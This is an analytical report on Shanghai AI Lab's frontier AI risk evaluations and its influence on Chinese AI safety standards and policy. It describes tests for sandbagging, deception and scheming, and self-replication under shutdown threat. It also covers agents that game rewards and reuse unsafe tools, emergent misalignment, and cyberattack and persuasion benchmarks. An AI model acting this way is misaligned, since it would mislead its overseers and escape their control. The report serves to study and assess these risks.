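A green rating can mean that a model behaves well or just that it isn't very capable. The team also measured general ability, mostly with the laboratory's OpenCompass platform. On GAIA, a test of multi-step tasks with tools, Meta's smallest Llama model scored 4.9 and OpenAI's o4-mini scored 61.2. A model that fails nearly all ordinary tool tasks is unlikely to copy itself to another machine, whatever its safety training, so its green rating is little evidence that a more capable successor would be safe.

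The test for uncontrolled AI research was narrower than its name suggests, measuring whether a model secretly works towards something else while seeming to share its developers' aims. This is an important danger, but a model could pass the test and still be able to do a great deal of AI research on its own. The green ratings therefore don't show how close these models were to speeding up AI development beyond human control.

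The results were least certain for biology and chemistry. The team could not rule out the yellow zone for most models, and said that a firmer judgement would need detailed threat modelling. Written tests can measure knowledge of hazardous facts, but not the practical skill needed to make a weapon. Even so, a cautious developer would treat these models as yellow until someone does the further work. Version 1.5 updated five other areas but not this one.

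The tests for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, affect how far the other results can be trusted, because if a model can recognise a test and hide what it can do, its scores in every other area may be too low. Some reasoning models reached the yellow zone for deception and scheming as a whole, so this concern has some basis in test results.

Shanghai AI Lab also found that newer models tended to have lower safety scores for cyber offence, persuasion and collusion. The cyber offence scores were falling even though the models were still in the green zone, so a single colour for each area would not show the decline.

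The thresholds are also open to dispute because the people who ran the tests chose them. Without numbers or clear conditions to define terms such as "manageable" and "intolerable", two teams could not reliably reach the same rating. Vague definitions are a common weakness. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of developers' risk policies, scored every provider it covered below 25% for defining how much risk is tolerable. Most scored close to zero for committing to look for risks they had not already listed.

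### Harder cyber tests in version 1.5

The February 2026 update, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), covers 13 newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. It adds 17 scenarios to PACEbench, the laboratory's test of autonomous cyberattacks, bringing the total to 32 environments. Depending on the environment, the agent has to exploit a single weakness, find the weak machines among harmless ones, link several steps into one attack, or get past active defences.

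*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice (F1.5)*, the laboratory's web summary of the update, gives scores for ten models. These are six of them, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Model | Single weakness | Several machines | Linked steps | Active defences | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
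| Qwen3-max | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0 | 0.19 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.47 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0 | 0.16 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0.06 |

The overall scores are consistent with a weighted average that gives the two middle tests 30% each and the other two 20% each. Models did fairly well against a single known target but much worse when they had to find the target first. The laboratory reports that no model completed a full multi-stage attack, so the low scores for linked steps presumably reflect partial progress.

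The laboratory also concludes that every model failed against production-grade defences, but its figures contradict this. Success was rare, but three models scored a third on that test, which probably means one success in three attempts. In a note under the scores, the laboratory attributes these successes to reasoning ability, though on the same page it classes one of the three, MiniMax-M2.1, as a standard model rather than a reasoning one.

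Scores like these are best read as a minimum estimate of what a model can do. In a separate set of hacking exercises, Liu and colleagues found that agents tended to succeed on the first try or not at all, because they were bad at recovering from errors. Part of that weakness may come from the software around the model, which the testers supply. A determined attacker could build better software, allow more attempts or step in when the model gets stuck.

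The update also proposes a defence called RvB (red team versus blue team). One agent attacks a system, another repairs the weaknesses the attack exposes, and the cycle repeats. After five rounds, the stronger models blocked at least 90% of attacks without disrupting the service. The method used about 18% fewer tokens than agents that simply cooperated. It helps whoever runs the system, but does not make the attacking model less capable.

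### Persuasion, and training models to resist it

The laboratory tests persuasion in two ways. In one, a model discusses a controversial topic with a person over several turns and tries to change the person's view. In the other, the model tries to influence AI agents in a simulated decision.

Version 1.5 tested ten new models. They shifted opinion in the intended direction in 82.2% to 98.8% of attempts, and manipulated votes in 65% to 94%. Attempts rarely pushed opinion the opposite way. Some smaller models were more persuasive than larger ones, so a developer can't assume that a small model is safe in this respect.

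These rates are high, but any shift above zero counts as a success. A model that moves every listener slightly would score 100%, twice the score of one that completely changes the minds of half of them. Liu and colleagues describe the new tests as persuasion between models, and language models may be easier to persuade than people. The results are better evidence that AI agents can mislead one another than that these models could change the result of an election.

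The team then tried to make models harder to persuade. It collected 9,566 records of human behaviour and added written reasoning about how people resist persuasion. It trained a model on these examples, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for keeping a consistent position, arguing logically and setting out its reasoning in the right format. This cut the measured shift in opinion by up to 62.36%, and the team reports no loss of general ability.

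That would help an agent deal with manipulative agents, but it doesn't stop a model from manipulating people, the risk that put most models in the yellow zone in 2025. Rewarding consistency could also make a model stubborn, and a good assistant should change its mind when someone shows that it is wrong. The reward for logical argument may limit this. A fair test would measure how often the trained model accepts good arguments as well as how often it resists bad ones.

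### Agents that change after release

Version 1.5 focuses more on models that become unsafe through further training or use. One example is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of flawed examples makes a model dishonest in unrelated areas. Liu and colleagues found that this could happen when just 1–5% of the training data was flawed.

Reducing the share of bad examples made models only slightly more honest. Developers would therefore have to filter out nearly all the bad data, and should still test the finished model for dishonesty. The problem is harder for companies that train on user feedback, because users may reward a false answer for being pleasant.

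An agent's behavior can also drift without any change to its parameters. Many agents store notes on past tasks and write or collect tools for later use. If an agent once got good feedback for skipping a safety check, it may save the shortcut and repeat it. A security flaw in a tool can affect every task that uses the tool. Liu and colleagues call this "misevolution".

The team tried to fix this by reminding agents about safety and adding restrictions to their instructions. This gave only superficial protection, and the agents still gamed their rewards and reused unsafe tools at rates the team considered significant. Testing before release can't cover this problem, because the notes and tools don't exist yet. Developers would need to inspect both while the agent is in use, which is again much harder when other people run the model.

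The team did not see a similar decline in safety when OpenClaw, an agent program, read and responded to other agents' posts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. They are right to be cautious about this result, because behaviour on one site over a limited period is weak evidence about agents with other tools and goals.

The laboratory also made its self-replication test harder. The new scenario limits the agent's resources and repeatedly threatens to shut it down, to see whether it tries to copy itself to survive. This separates whether a model can replicate from whether it would do so without an instruction, which a simple copying exercise does not.

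The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives results for five leading models from the third quarter of 2025 on the steps needed for self-replication. The models were best at the early steps, such as getting money and computing power, and struggled with later ones, such as installing themselves on new machines and keeping access. AISI warns that even a perfect score would not prove that a model could replicate in the real world or would try to. The two sets of tests differ too much to compare scores directly, but copying files in a prepared environment is clearly much easier than continuing to run outside one.

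### How the risks have grown since

The models in both reports are now old. Concordia AI's separate monitoring platform, which tracks new releases, gives a better idea of the trend. It calculates a risk index for cyber offence, biology, chemistry and loss of control.

Its first results, in *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, cover the year to the third quarter of 2025. The highest index for any model rose by 31% in cyber offence, 38% in biology, 17% in chemistry and 50% in loss of control. The index stayed low in all four areas for the GPT and Claude families, though they were among the most capable, so it evidently reflects safeguards as well as ability. DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax models peaked early, then improved in some areas.

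The 2026 results are more worrying. Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, reported in May that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stalled. In August it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Concordia AI had launched version 2.0 of the platform in July, so changes to the tests may explain part of the rise. But the rise is far larger than anything in the first report, and applying the laboratory's green ratings from 2025 to models released since would be unwise.

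The May and August findings could both be right if abilities grew faster than safeguards, which is the imbalance Zhou's AI-45° Law warns about. The organisation that measured this imbalance is outside the laboratory, but it helped write the laboratory's framework.

### Does the laboratory test its own models this way?

The two risk reports are the laboratory's main published risk assessments, and they cover competitors' models but none of its own Intern models, whose release it controls. InternLM3 came out six months before the first report, and Intern-S1 came out six months before the second report's cut-off date. The trillion-parameter Intern-S1-Pro came out four days after that cut-off.

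The laboratory has done some related testing on its Safin models, but it built those for safety research, and the tests cover only some of the framework's seven areas. Atria Dawn is a more pressing case because anyone can download it and it beat its Chinese rivals on the CyberGym security benchmark. A strong score on a security benchmark is a good reason to publish a full cyber risk assessment before releasing a model's parameters, though it doesn't show that the model is dangerous.

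The laboratory's open DeepSight toolkit combines DeepSafe, which runs safety tests from more than 25 datasets, with DeepScan, which helps developers diagnose the problems those tests reveal. DeepSafe includes benchmarks from the laboratory's own risk work, so outsiders can repeat some of its measurements. Outside testing is especially valuable for open-weight models because anyone can run them without the developer's permission.

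DeepSeek has gone further by paying for an outside assessment. Concordia AI designed and ran the tests for its *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), published in November, and interpreted the results. DeepSeek agreed in advance to a fee that didn't depend on the outcome, and it did not review, change or veto the findings. Those terms stop a developer from quietly rewriting a bad result, but an assessor may still feel commercial pressure if it wants to be hired again. If "0813" in the model's name is a date, the assessment came out more than three months later, too late to influence DeepSeek's decision about whether to release the model.

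## How much influence does the laboratory have on AI safety policy?

The laboratory's strongest claim to influence is that, since March 2026, Zhou has chaired the group that drafts China's AI safety standards. National standards could bind developers, whom the laboratory itself can only advise. Most of the other evidence consists of speeches, signatures and memberships, which are hard to connect to any decision.

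### Zhou's working group at TC260

TC260 is the national committee that drafts most of China's AI safety standards. Its chairman is a deputy director of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. TC260 used to handle AI mainly in a group that also covered subjects such as quantum computing. On March 20, 2026, it announced a dedicated AI Safety Working Group, WG9, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. Zhou's four vice-chairs come from the national cybersecurity emergency team, a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, a state centre that evaluates IT security, and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry.

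WG9's job is to study existing AI safety standards, propose a system of new ones and write them, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee opened solicitation on membership* (2026). Members must have legal status in China, but foreign companies can join through their Chinese subsidiaries. The group has 89 members, including the local arms of Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business, Dell and Siemens, according to SESEC's *SAC/TC260 First Standards Week of 2026* (2026), a report from a European project that follows Chinese standards.

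At the first meeting, on March 31, Zhou asked the group to anticipate frontier risks and to explore ways for countries to recognise each other's test results. A developer could then test a model once instead of repeating similar tests in every country. An action plan from WAIC in July 2025 had already proposed shared platforms for mutually recognised safety tests.

Four days later TC260 published its priorities for 2026:

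- sorting AI applications by security risk
- assessing the maturity of AI security capabilities
- AI services that imitate people
- agents
- guardrails
- data security and personal information

Biological weapons and loss of control, both central to the laboratory's framework, do not appear by name. Standards for agents and guardrails might address some of these risks. But agents were already a national concern, because the agent program OpenClaw had spread quickly in China and several government bodies had issued warnings about it.

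Two of the group's projects are mandatory standards. One covers AI services that imitate people, and WG9's leaders expect it to be approved in April 2027. The other sets requirements for agents on permissions, tool use, logs, human intervention in high-risk operations and emergency shutdown. Some participants object that nobody has clearly defined an agent and that it is too early for binding rules. The laboratory's influence over either text is hard to see. CAC proposed the agent standard and China Mobile leads its drafting, while the standard on services that imitate people accompanies a CAC regulation.

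WG9 met again in Shanghai in May, when more than 350 people from over 200 organisations discussed 16 proposed standards, according to Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026). In July, TC260 asked for public comments on the first item in the list above, the method for sorting AI applications (Mok, *Security Classification and Grading Methods for Artificial Intelligence Applications*, 2026). The method is a visible product of the group, but Zhou can't take much credit for starting it, because the March meeting agenda published by SESEC (2026) already lists it as a draft for comment.

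The laboratory's own ideas are more likely to appear in the maturity assessment, which was on the same March agenda. In July, Xu Jia, a researcher at the laboratory, presented a "Safety Capability Maturity Model" to Chinese and foreign experts. If the final standard follows that model, outsiders will be able to trace the laboratory's influence on a national rule.

The laboratory may also have done drafting work before WG9. TC260's draft guide to the safe use of AI applications, from January 2026, lists 22 organisations that helped write it, including the Shanghai AI Innovation Centre, which is probably the laboratory's registered name. The centre was a small part of a large committee that also included ministries' data centres, two state banks, Huawei and Alibaba's cloud company.

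TC260's broader guidance has moved towards the laboratory's concerns. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) found growing concern about the abuse of open-source models and loss of control in the committee's September 2025 AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the laboratory, called the new version a "major leap" in a commentary on CAC's website, according to China Daily. The commentary suggests that the regulator finds the laboratory's experts useful in explaining its policy, but doesn't show that they wrote it. Version 3.0 followed in September 2026, six months after Zhou took over WG9, but the timing alone doesn't show who shaped it.

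### The industry's safety commitments

In December 2024 the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, which is linked to CAICT, published voluntary safety commitments from 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. The companies promised to set up safety teams, test their models, protect data and infrastructure, be open about their models and advance research on frontier safety.

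CnAISDA, a network of Chinese institutions that includes the laboratory, released a revised version of the companies' commitments at WAIC in July 2025. According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on the conference, the companies added promises to prevent risks "in frontier fields", assess misuse in high-risk settings and take part in international discussions. Five more companies joined, including ZTE and Vivo, but AI Frontiers noted that DeepSeek was missing from the second round.

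It isn't clear whether the laboratory signed. The published accounts describe the signatories as companies, which would exclude a research institute, but they name only some of the original 17. The revised text doesn't define frontier risks, though companies could take a definition from the laboratory's risk framework, which came out the same month. CAICT has collected 43 examples of how companies carry out the promises, but Concordia AI found them too general to show what any one company does.

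### A network without a staff

The laboratory is a founding member of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. CnAISDA, launched in Paris in February 2025, is a network of about eight existing institutions, whereas Britain and the United States created new government bodies for this work. Its other founding members include Tsinghua and Peking universities, CAICT and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI). Zhou is one of the network's listed leaders.

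Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, argue that this structure let the government avoid choosing between groups in Beijing and Shanghai that had been competing to become the national institute. The network mainly represents China abroad and doesn't test models itself. In mid-2025 it seemed to have no staff or budget of its own, while the British institute had over 100 staff and about £50 million a year. The network's address and phone number were at Tsinghua, so the laboratory was not central even within the network.

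Little seems to have changed since. Tsinghua University's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026) describes the July event where Xu presented the maturity model. CnAISDA organised it with four co-hosts, three of them Tsinghua institutes, and more than 70 people attended, including members of British, American and Singaporean delegations. The university still calls CnAISDA a "collaborative network" and mentions no separate staff or budget. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* predicts that the world AI organisation China has proposed will replace the network as the country's main international vehicle for AI safety.

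### WAIC and the International Dialogues

Zhou has spoken on safety at WAIC every year since 2024. That year he gave the AI-45° keynote and joined the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio at a safety forum run by Concordia AI. In 2025 he sat on a main-stage panel and spoke at a science session that the laboratory helped organise. In 2026, when President Xi Jinping opened the conference, Zhou and Bengio were again among the experts at Concordia AI's forum, which discussed topics including open weights and AI systems that improve themselves. Speaking slots are fairly common, since Concordia AI counted 15 safety and governance forums in 2024 and 16 in 2025.

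In his 2025 speech, Zhou proposed his most concrete policy idea, a scale from L1 to L5 that ties safety standards to capability. An L4 system, for example, could outperform 99% of human experts in many fields and would need a developed ability to reflect on its own behaviour. The scale is more useful to a regulator than a 45-degree line because reaching a level would trigger a requirement, although someone would still have to devise a test for reflection.

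Officials have at least noticed Zhou's ideas. In a speech at WAIC in 2025, Huo Fupeng, who runs a centre at China's powerful economic planning agency, cited the AI-45° Law as a leading Chinese example of thinking on frontier safety. This is better evidence of influence than praise in state media, but it doesn't show that Zhou's ideas have shaped any rules.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are smaller meetings where Chinese and Western scientists agree on joint statements. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists who signed the first four:

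| Meeting | Signatories from the laboratory | What the statement called for |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | None | Coordinated research and governance |
| Beijing, March 2024 | None | Red lines against AI that copies or improves itself, seeks power, deceives its makers, or helps with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction |
| Venice, September 2024 | Lu Chaochao, Yang Chao | Emergency agreements between countries, safety guarantees for advanced models, research on verification |
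| Shanghai, July 2025 | Lu Chaochao, Fu Jie | Safety assurance from developers, verifiable global red lines, systems designed to be safe from the start |

The laboratory co-hosted the Shanghai meeting, which was about AI systems that deceive people and escape human control. The meeting's statement mainly claimed that some current systems had already shown the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' safety measures. Zhou attended but is not among the listed signatories. Afterwards the scientists presented the statement to senior Chinese officials and technology executives. This is the closest the laboratory's people have come to arguing for red lines directly to the government, but IDAIS reports no promise in return.

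These meetings may have influenced the laboratory as much as it influenced them. Most of the Beijing red lines, including self-replication, deception and cyberattacks, reappeared 16 months later as test areas in the laboratory's framework.

A fifth dialogue took place in London in 2026. The signatories warned that within a year people with few technical skills would have some of the cyberattack capabilities of states, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). The university names several of the scientists who took part, and none of them are from the laboratory.

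Zhou may have had more say over another international text. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) lists him on its 14-member steering committee with Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark. Committee members usually have more influence over a report's content than people who sign the finished version, though the contributors took part as individuals.

### What foreign analysts think

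Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, saw the laboratory's 2025 risk tests as a sign that Chinese work was converging with British and American work in both the risks studied and the methods. The laboratory used Inspect, the British institute's testing software. Shared software makes it easier to repeat a test in another country, which is a precondition for the mutual recognition Zhou wants. AI Frontiers calls the laboratory's testing a promising sign that China could be doing substantive work on global risks.

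The same article is much less positive about China as a whole, describing its AI safety work as far less mature than American work and secondary to economic growth. It also says that none of the Chinese companies that signed the 2024 international safety commitments in Seoul had fulfilled them, though compliance was patchy elsewhere too. China's testing has since broadened. In February 2026 CAICT added deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse to its safety benchmark, but its first results that year covered only agents that run on people's own devices.

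Outsiders also disagree about China's intentions. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), by MIRI, an American research institute that warns of extinction from AI, collects statements by Chinese leaders in favour of human control and global rules. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, thinks China has little willingness to make or keep strong safety commitments, according to *AI rivalry overshadows push for guardrails at Xi-Trump talks* in Hürriyet Daily News. Whether China makes and keeps such commitments is the right standard for judging influence, because leaders can endorse safety in speeches without restricting their companies.

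The laboratory's ties to the state give it access to policymakers but complicate its work abroad. Chinese regulators have often included political control of content in "safety". Singer and colleagues note that the safety assessments under China's 2023 rules on generative AI are mainly meant to prevent politically sensitive output. A foreign institute could reasonably accept a Chinese result on cyberattacks and reject one on "harmful" speech, so mutual recognition would have to be decided separately for each test.

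The laboratory also releases models openly. Bengio has warned that publishing the parameters of ever more powerful models could lead to catastrophe. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who speaks for CnAISDA, replied that open models may be easier to misuse, but their transparency helps people find problems. Both points are true, but Bengio's argument is stronger for the most capable models, because finding a flaw doesn't repair the copies people have already downloaded, and retraining can undo safeguards, as it did with Safin-1.5.

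American officials worry instead that technical cooperation on safety could improve China's dual-use capabilities, meaning those with both civilian and military uses. In March 2025 the United States put BAAI, the laboratory's partner in CnAISDA, on its Entity List, which restricts trade and technology transfers. The listing still allows non-commercial contact, but the exact limits are unclear enough to discourage it. Fu responds that the major powers should set aside their rivalry where the risks are catastrophic. Singapore's work with BAAI on red-teaming shows that some cooperation is practical. The danger also depends on what the partners share, since sharing a method for measuring whether a model deceives its users is far less dangerous than sharing a working cyberattack.
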